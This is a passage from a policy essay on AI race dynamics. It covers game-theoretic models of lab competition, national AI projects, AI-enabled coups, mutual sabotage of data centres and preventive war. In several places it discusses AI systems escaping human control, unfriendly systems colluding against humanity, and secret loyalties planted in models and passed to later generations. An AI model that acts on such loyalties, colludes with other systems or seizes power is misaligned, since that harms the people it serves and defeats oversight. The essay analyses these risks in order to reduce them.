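Governments could try to reduce the number of labs or make winning less valuable. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent. Reducing the prize's share of the labs' total value from half to a quarter lowers it to 49 percent.

Removing one lab of three reduces the danger slightly more than halving the prize does. The hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, compared with 5.75 percent if the prize is halved. The prize looks slightly more important in the earlier comparison because that comparison cuts the prize's share from a half to a quarter, which requires shrinking the prize itself by two-thirds.

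Much more depends on whether speed decides who wins. If three labs compete for the same prize but arriving early doesn't improve their chances, the risk is 12 percent. The market would move in this direction if customers could easily switch to a later, safer model. Gan finds that removing the reward for speed provides 91 percent of the benefit of a common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if labs already fully consider the hazard they create. The shares differ because the reward for speed and labs' failure to fully consider the hazard make each other worse.

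*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms, but from different assumptions. Firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of that total on speed, and the risk rises. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own computing power, so an extra lab also adds resources.

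When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from reaching the goal. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This could explain why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they may sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

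The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on this critical number. More resources always speed up development, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on total computing power could therefore make development less safe in an industry with only a few leading firms. This risk is smaller with a cap like Larsen and Dean's, which doesn't limit safety research.

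Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more optimistic than Gan about one firm slowing down first. If a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have the same effect on private firms. In Gan's model, labs also slow down in response to a large act of restraint, but only slightly. A firm's voluntary promise to slow down may also not be convincing enough to influence its rivals.

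### Does open sharing slow a race or tighten it?

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even without one. No lab could get ahead by doing more research, because its rivals would advance just as far.

Sharing also changes how a lab weighs the hazard. If one of three labs does more research, it brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion. The lab therefore faces the same trade-off between speed and danger as someone setting a common rule for all three. Without sharing, removing the reward for speed would leave the labs going somewhat faster than under such a rule, since each could still reduce only its own part of the hazard.

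In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing code and methods would bring more developers close to the frontier and make the last stage of the race tighter. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test, and developers can start only once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with many close rivals would probably lose its place to someone less careful. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the AI slower or less capable.

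Both arguments start with labs that have the same knowledge, but they differ on whether one lab can still pull ahead. In Gan's ideal case it can't, because everyone gets each new discovery immediately. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can still beat equally capable rivals by cutting precautions, and the winner's safety falls to zero as the gap between the top two teams closes.

In practice, publication is closer to what Bostrom described. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, which in Gan's model multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.25. Labs also keep some research private, and published findings reach foreign competitors that the model leaves out. Partial sharing could therefore leave the leader too little time to be cautious while still rewarding labs for getting ahead.

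Secrecy also has drawbacks. Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that a small group captured the benefits of AI, and Elon Musk gave this as one of his reasons for founding OpenAI. But if hardware has built up unused, as it might during a long pause, and one last idea is enough to start the transition, openness lets a small group add that idea to what everyone knows and win. Bostrom was more favourable towards sharing safety methods and letting outsiders see a project's goals, since neither helps competitors go much faster.

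### When rivals hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms could limit their own speed of AI development without government help. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen, and it would end both firms' profits.

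A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard *λ*, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where safety has kept up:

| Effective hazard | What can happen |
|---|---|
| λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is stable, but permanent restraint isn't |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and restraint are stable |
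| λ > (1 − g)α | Restraint is stable, but permanent racing isn't |

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half its full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research generally makes restraint easier, because a firm that waits for it gives up less progress. If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, raising *g* to 0.9 would lower the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do. In one example, the leader can stay safe while its rival catches up. Waiting is worthwhile if the leader expects both firms to hold back after that. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races immediately, because that earns it about 1.5 percent more. Both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone.

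Restraint in this model also leaves the firms evenly matched. The follower goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits for it unless safety is too far behind, in which case the leader prefers to keep racing to protect its lead. A slowdown could therefore produce two evenly matched firms that both stay careful, a more hopeful result than Armstrong and colleagues' model gives for a close race.

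The difference arises partly because only one of the models lets firms respond to each other's moves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of a race can keep both of them slow.

That threat works less well if firms hide their best models. Suppose each firm sees only what the other has released, and releases come six months after development. With *g* at one half, a firm that secretly raced for those six months would gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. Restraint fails however short the delay if the hazard is low, survives only short delays if the hazard is intermediate, and can survive any delay if the hazard is high enough. Embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before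 release.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask a similar question about two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. *C* is the harm from losing control divided by the value of winning safely. If *C* is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

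The result depends on how far apart the states are in capability. The table applies the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states and to a pair in which the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both choose the same policy. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that small differences in capability matter a lot.

| Cost of losing control, C | States level | One state well ahead |
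|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Catching up therefore has mixed effects. Two evenly matched states can sustain a moratorium when the cost is 1.6, while a state that is well behind won't join one until the cost reaches 3.6, because racing is its only real chance of winning. But above 3.6, the unequal pair is sure to pause, while the evenly matched pair may still race if neither trusts the other. A slowdown that let China catch up could make an agreement possible sooner but more dependent on trust.

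A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a moratorium easier to sustain. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the cost at which evenly matched states can sustain one falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder, but their model has only two.

In some models, the risk of catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the chance of catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy AI. This makes sense if a state would face the same risk whether it or its rival went first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can lower the risk by pausing, so a large enough potential loss changes its choice. In practice, the question is whether the rival would go ahead even if the state paused.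 In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner gains.

Catching up could also lead a cautious follower to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A long lead would then keep such a follower from using AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, but the leader could lose that lead by slowing down.

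### What the models leave out

In most of these models, fewer racers look better partly because any winner that keeps control of its AI counts as a success. The payoffs leave out the possibility that the winner then uses its AI to seize power. Enmity lowers the losers' payoffs, but only because they would rather have won.

The models also leave out the possibility that rivals find each other's mistakes. A competitor has a commercial reason to test another company's AI and publicise its faults, whereas a monopolist might keep quiet about the faults in its own. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other only to see who is ahead. If this scrutiny prevents disasters, adding a developer could have some safety benefit.

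In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three, which corresponds to almost twice as much total hazard. At the speeds in the model, the third lab's scrutiny would have to remove about 45 percent of the hazard just to offset the faster race. It would probably have to remove more, because Gan's labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive.

Different AI systems might also restrain each other. Bostrom thought this was a weak argument for openness, because shared code can mean shared flaws, and having many AIs doesn't ensure that any of them will protect people. Complex systems can also fail because of how their parts interact, as trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash on American stock markets. Bostrom noted that if variety among AIs did help, a single developer could build several different ones and make sure none was much stronger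 than the rest.

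## One national AI project or several companies

In the race models, any winner that keeps control of its AI counts as a success, regardless of how it uses that control. One proposal would replace America's competing AI companies with a single national project. This would end the race inside the United States, but it would also put the country's most advanced AI under one organisation, and people outside it would have to trust whoever ran it.

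### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea of a national AI project widely known in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some kind of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people). He thought start-ups couldn't keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and that a technology this powerful belonged under a government chain of command. He also wanted a comfortable lead over China, so that the project could use some of that time to work on safety.

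*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives some support to his worry about security. It draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and former government hackers, and reports severe weaknesses in frontier AI security. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and protect.

Merging the companies would also pool their chips. If the US and China each pooled all their chips, the American advantage in computing power would be ninefold instead of 3.5-fold, and by the square-root rule American research would go three times as fast as China's instead of 1.9 times. The American project could then build a longer lead and pause for longer near the end.

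Some current advocates of public ownership have other reasons. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Neither reason requires a single project. The American government has two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and has long had them compete.

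The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a national AI project, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that hardly anyone in America was building a bomb before the government took over, so the Manhattan Project sped up the work. A national AI project would have to absorb several large companies that are already working at full speed, and reorganising them could easily delay development by months.

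American policy is going the other way for now. When the White House announced its accord with the AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Adam Thierer argues against central management in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and points out that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for it.

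### Forethought's case against it

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote the most careful analysis of the proposal, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think it very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate too much power.

Merging American AI developers into one project would probably reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competing companies also expose each other's faults and may publish safety research to look responsible.

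A single national project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. China might respond by merging its own companies, possibly faster than the United States could. It could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The pooled project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, which would offset some of the advantage from its extra chips. And if the government had created it to beat China, stopping at the most dangerous moment would be politically difficult even with a long lead.

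How strongly China would react to an official merger depends partly on whether its officials already see American AI labs as part of a national-security project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more the labs stress the military dangers of AI, the more reason China has to see them that way. If Chinese officials already do, a merger might change Chinese policy less than Hadshar and Davidson fear.

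Forethought is also unsure whether a merger would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would attract more serious attacks, and probably earlier ones. Thieves need to breach only one project to get a frontier model. If they had a 30 percent chance against a merged project, three separate companies would be equally safe only if the chance against each were about 11 percent. The government could try to reduce the risk to that level by providing or requiring strong security at all three. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to steal a model and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

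A single national project would concentrate power more than several companies would. Nobody outside the project would have the same expertise to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors to keep up with, the project wouldn't need to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

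A government could design the project to limit these dangers. It could require the project to share the models it trains and tests with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. It could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would protect people less reliably than competition does. A company with rivals sells its best models to keep its customers, but a monopoly would do so only while the rule lasted, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the rule.

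Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from this below 10 percent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. As an invented example, suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the risk of a takeover by people from 3 to 6 percent. If both outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if the risk of losing control starts above 15 percent. Two people could therefore agree about everything a merger would do and still disagree about whether to have one, because they estimate that starting risk differently.

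### Whether a merger is coming anyway

Some people support a single project because they think one is inevitable and would rather plan it well. They think it is inevitable partly because training costs keep rising. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs point to fewer projects, not necessarily one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can share the revenue and both cover their costs.

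Another reason is that the leading company might pull so far ahead that it dominates everyone anyway. Forethought suggests preventing this by making the leader sell its rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Effective computing power counts better methods as if they were extra chips.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the effective computing power used in training has been growing more than tenfold a year, so such a model would be at most about a year behind. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule would change little today. It would matter if progress became so fast that tenfold growth took only weeks.

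The government may also take control without merging the companies. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a single project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, and that the government will probably gain influence over separate labs through many smaller measures. In early 2026, during a contract dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. If a government can do that to each company, having several companies limits its power less than it appears to.

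### How a few people could seize power

Coup plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could remove that protection by doing the work of soldiers, officials and experts. The report identifies three main dangers, only one of which clearly requires having better AI than everyone else.

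| Danger | Does it need a lead in AI? | What another developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI soldiers and officials obey one leader personally | No, but the leader needs authority over the army or government | Refuse to supply them |
| AI systems are secretly loyal to whoever tampered with them | No, but the tampering must go unnoticed | Detect it, or do the same |
| A few people have exclusive use of AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design | Yes | Give others comparable AI |

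A head of state could bring about the first danger with ordinary, widely available AI if it were good enough to replace soldiers. One company might refuse to supply AI for this purpose, but the leader could turn to a more willing competitor. This danger may be the most familiar, since democracies now tend to decline as elected leaders gradually extend their powers, according to research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026).

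An AI with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later generations if it helped to train them. Competing developers would help to expose the loyalty, because they would have both the skill to find it and a reason to announce it. But every developer also has insiders who might plant one, so more companies would mean more possible culprits, though each would probably control a smaller share of the AI that the government relied on.

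A single project increases the danger of exclusive access more than any other danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive who, together with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the company's next model and gradually turns it to their own purposes. With a single project, nobody else in the country would have a comparable model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case, in which progress is so explosive that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes the world's government.

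The danger here depends on how far the plotters are ahead of anyone who might resist them. If a company keeps a new model private for six months while its nearest rival is three months behind, the plotters have about three months in which nobody can match them. The army, the courts and the press may be much further behind, because they use only released models. Giving outsiders early access to the best model could therefore protect people more than adding another secretive company.

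Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander could seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the same idea works for AI only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Three AI companies wouldn't meet that condition if they all rented computing power from the same provider and it sided with people trying to seize power.

The risk of a coup also adds to the risk of losing control of AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that people who attempted a coup with AI would have to trust it with enormous power and couldn't easily have others supervise it, so a misaligned system could seize power for itself.

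### Would several AI systems protect humanity?

Having several developers might also help if nobody controls the AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for this, in which one system in ten shares humanity's values, relies on a large population of systems, and a handful of companies might not produce one. With only a few systems, the result depends on how many friendly ones humanity needs. Assuming that each system turns out well or badly independently of the others, the chances are:

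| Number of systems | At least one friendly | Most of them friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% |

If each AI system is more likely to be unfriendly than friendly, ten systems are far safer than one when a single friendly system is enough to protect us, but much worse when we need most of them to be friendly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity needs a "critical mass" of friendly systems but don't say how large it is, so their argument could support either conclusion. If each system were more likely than not to be friendly, adding systems would help in both cases, but a single system would also be much safer.

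The unfriendly systems must also fail to unite. Nine systems with nine different goals might lose less by dividing the world among themselves than by fighting over it. If they could make agreements that none could break, they would act much like a single system, and the friendly one would face all nine. Systems trained on each other's outputs might cooperate especially easily, since they would probably predict each other well.

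Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity's place in a coalition of AI systems to that of a small state in an alliance, but small states get a place because they have something to offer, such as a port or a vote. Early in the transition, humans would have a lot to offer because they would own the data centres and power stations that every AI system needed. If two equally strong systems were in conflict, human support could decide which one won. Once AI systems could build and run this infrastructure themselves, they would have little reason to bargain with humans.

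Several systems may not coexist for long. In the paper's model, the first system eliminates the second unless the second prepares a defence in time. Attackers have an advantage when neither side invests much. If a network has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the defender missed the attacker's flaw. If the defender finds and fixes 95, the chance drops to 5 percent. Defence can therefore win, but it takes a lot of work, and a system that arrives late has less time to do it.

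Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the second system probably arrives months after the first, while attack and defence both take days. They calculate that the chance of ending up with one system is then at least 92 percent. If an attack takes six days and a defence three, the second system survives only if it arrives within three days of the first. A slowdown that reduced the lag between them from six months to two would therefore hardly change the outcome.

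The argument is therefore most convincing when many different systems arrive close together, while people still control something the systems need. A slowdown could help with the timing, but it might produce only three or four contenders that share much of their technology.

### The weakest link

Stein-Perlman's worry that each additional lab might cause a catastrophe is also an argument for a merger. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 percent chance of releasing an AI system that causes one. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is

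1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This is 5.9 percent for three developers and 18.3 percent for ten. Even if nobody races, one careful company can't make the world safe if another releases something dangerous three months later.

People who favor several companies have two good replies. One is that the developers' chances of having an AI go wrong aren't independent, since they use similar methods and make similar mistakes. The other is that if one developer's AI goes wrong, the others can use theirs to contain it. The table shows how much each reply could change the result.

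| Assumption | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 2% | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| All the risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Independent mistakes, and each other developer has a 30% chance of containing one | 2% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

With containment, three developers are slightly more dangerous than one, but ten are safer. For three developers to be as safe as one, each of the others would need about a 42 percent chance of containing the disaster. That is plausible for an AI system hacking computers or stealing money, which others could notice and block. It is much less plausible for an engineered disease, because defenders might have to protect billions of people after it had spread. A third developer adds little protection if whatever defeated the second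 one's defences would also defeat its own.

The two replies are also in tension. If developers share the same flaws, a disaster at one suggests that the others' AI may be unreliable too, which would make them poor defenders. More independence would make them better defenders, but it would raise both the chance that at least one system is good and the chance that at least one is bad. Which matters more depends on whether a good system can stop a bad one.

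One developer could do a lot of good by finding a reliable method of making AI safe and showing that it works commercially. Regulators could then require it of everyone else. Having several developers means more attempts to find such a method, and one developer's failure may convince the others that the danger is real. More attempts seem most valuable while mistakes are still survivable, and are harder to justify once a single mistake could be irreversible.

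Merging companies also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of risky releases. If a single project released ten models, each with an independent 2 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would again be 18.3 percent. A merger reduces this risk only if the project releases fewer models or tests them better than the separate companies would have.

### What a delay would change

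A delay gives governments time to prepare for these dangers, which matters because laws and institutions don't speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of America's drug regulator, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. The regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

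Governments would need to use the time well. They could, for example, require audits for secret loyalties and make sure that military AI obeys the law instead of a particular person. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only before the transition. The winner would be much harder to persuade afterwards. In October President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026). Congress would have to pass any binding rules, and it is unlikely to do so during a pause of a few weeks.

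A slowdown could also shrink the leading developer's advantage, which plotters would need for exclusive access to the most capable AI. In Gan's worked case, a six-month halt by the leader cuts the gap from six months of progress to less than two. The protection this gives against a coup depends on who catches up. A second American company could supply AI to the courts or to loyal parts of the army during an attempted coup in Washington. A Chinese company that had caught up might stop the plotters from dominating the world, but it would do little to protect American democracy. If every American company slowed down equally, their order would stay the same and China would gain most, which would help less to prevent a coup in the United States.

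More followers would also mean more chances for a disastrous mistake. In AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal worried that computing power could become cheap enough for many people to build unsafe AGI before anyone had learned to build it safely. If a delay raised the number of developers from three to ten, the risk from each would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent to keep the chance of at least one disaster at 5.9 percent. That might be realistic if the leaders spent the time on safety research and the newcomers adopted the results. It is much less likely if the newcomers are hard to find or regulate.

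Delay could become a reason to merge the companies. As the American lead over China shrank, pooling the companies' chips would look like a quick way to restore it. Enforcing a slowdown would also make a merger easier, since the government would already be inspecting data centres and deciding which models companies could train. Forethought suggests requiring central approval for much more capable models, to govern several projects without merging them. But the officials who gave approval would gain much of the power that Hadshar and Davidson worry a single project would have.

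Slowing development could make a merger less likely by improving AI companies' finances. Schneier on Security argues that these companies struggle to make a profit because a new model loses its value within months, when a better one appears. If every company released models less often, each model would have longer to earn back its cost, and fewer companies might need a government rescue.

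## Rivals of similar strength: sabotage, war and loss of control

If a delay lets China draw level with the United States, each government will worry that the other could suddenly pull ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such rivals would restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

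### How mutual sabotage would work

The argument is that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear weapons. No promise of good behaviour would reassure those countries, so they would try to sabotage a project to build it before the project succeeded. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try, and more reason to go slowly or negotiate.

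Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They consider it the most likely way for a state to gain a dominant lead, and also a likely way for that state to lose control of its AI. Other countries, including allies, would then have a reason to stop the recursion even if they didn't fear the government running it.

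The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Under MAIM, a rival acts first and aims at the AI project itself, whereas in nuclear deterrence each side promises to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

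The standoff depends on four conditions. Each state must be able to see what its rival's projects are doing. It must also be able to damage them, which Hendrycks and Khoja think is currently easy. Frontier data centres are very large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground, most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both sides must know roughly which developments would provoke an attack. Finally, an attack must not lead to a general war, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities.

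### Would the threat hold?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that nobody can draw a clear threshold for an attack. AI does a little more of the work of AI research each month, and no single step seems to justify attacking. Drawing the line earlier doesn't help much, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. The recent speed-up that Amodei described fits this, since it is hard to name a month in which it crossed a line.

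Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a full recursion is distinct from research in which AI only assists people, and that threats can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test this. But in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy as evidence against MAIM, because if it deters attacks on power stations, it might also deter China from attacking an American data centre.

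As a rough calculation, suppose Chinese leaders think an American project has a 50 percent chance of giving the United States dominance, and they count that as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 500. Before counting the risk of war, a strike with a 60 percent chance of stopping the project would reduce their expected loss by 30. The strike would therefore be worthwhile only if its chance of starting a war were below 6 percent.

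Sabotage may also only delay a rival's project. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but did not halt it. A state that wanted a lasting delay would have to keep attacking. With a 6 percent risk of war each time, five attacks would carry a total risk of about 27 percent.

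RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on until a rival destroys it, so the threat doesn't make carrying on much worse than stopping. The reply is that a state needn't give up AI altogether. It could avoid the most alarming methods and keep everything else, or it could spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project and reveal the state's intentions to everyone. This reply is reasonable if the threat concerns one dangerous method, such as recursion, but not if it concerns advanced AI in general.

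Visibility may be less of a problem, at least for China. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that American security will be too weak to stop China from tracking American projects. But it adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. They could see what an American company was doing and still not think it worth attacking.

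Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right about poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, which would frighten rivals under any doctrine, but this doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

### What a delay does to the standoff

A slower pace affects all four conditions, and each effect has a drawback:

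| Condition | How a slower pace helps | How it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Visible projects | Rivals have longer to notice a recursion | Developers have longer to build secret sites |
| Vulnerable data centres | Rivals can try mild sabotage first | Owners have longer to bury or disperse their computers |
| Clear thresholds | Governments have longer to agree on them | Smaller steps are easier to excuse |
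| Controlled escalation | Leaders can talk between steps | A longer standoff allows more incidents |

The drawback looks most serious for the vulnerability of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the fact that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage takes time and effort that a developer in a race can hardly spare. If a rule limits everyone's speed, a developer gives up much less by protecting its project. Parrack even recommends using a slower period to improve security.

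Better security has benefits, but it also removes the least violent forms of interference. One reader of Wildeford and Delaney's essay pointed out that when a state steals a rival's model, the gap between them narrows and there is less reason to attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

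Hiding a project also gets easier. If the computing power needed falls sixfold a year, a training run that fills a one-gigawatt data centre today would need only about 28 megawatts after two years, and many ordinary data centres are larger than that. During a long halt, a government could then match the frontier, and perhaps pass it, at an unremarkable-looking site.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make AI projects harder to destroy than keep data centres vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter attacks by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive them, without slowing its progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience makes a surprise attack less tempting in a crisis, but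 it also protects a state that is trying to dominate the others. Resilience makes most sense if a state can survive coming second in AI.

Sarah Kreps questions whether delay helps in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Faster development would shorten this period. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with similar uncertainty from 1945 to 1962, and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

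But Kreps also assumes that states can observe roughly how advanced each other's AI is. A race gives them strong reasons to hide their progress, and Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety. A slow, open approach would reduce the uncertainty Kreps worries about without adding those pressures. Her argument is a stronger objection to a slowdown in which everyone works in secret.

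### Why a state might strike first

According to power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Another explanation for why shifts in power can lead to war is that states can't make binding promises about the future. A rising state might promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody could hold it to this once it was strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning, even though a deal that both sides kept would be better for both.

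Suppose a secure future is worth 100 to a state. Attacking now would give it a 50 percent chance of that future, but the war would do it 20 worth of damage, so an attack is worth 30. The state waits if it expects its position to be worth 60 once its rival has advanced, but attacks if it expects only 10. If the damage would be more than 40, perhaps because the war might become nuclear, the state waits in both cases.

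Both leaders and followers can be in this position. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's army would be too strong to beat by 1917. In 1941, Japan had been cut off from American oil and attacked while it still had fuel. In AI, a leader might attack a follower that was about to match it, and a follower might attack a leader that was about to start a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

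A slower transition would give a worried state more time to catch up, steal a model or negotiate, but it wouldn't necessarily improve where the state expected to end up. If Chinese leaders were certain that America would eventually dominate them, spreading the transition over five years instead of one would postpone their reason to attack without removing it. An agreement that changed the outcome they expected would do more to prevent an attack.

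### Near-parity or a widening gap?

There is some evidence that near-equals are more likely to fight. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. But other scholars dispute his choice of cases, and the two cases since 1945 both ended peacefully.

Other evidence suggests that a wide gap between rivals is worse. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think war is unlikely overall, but more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival's. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

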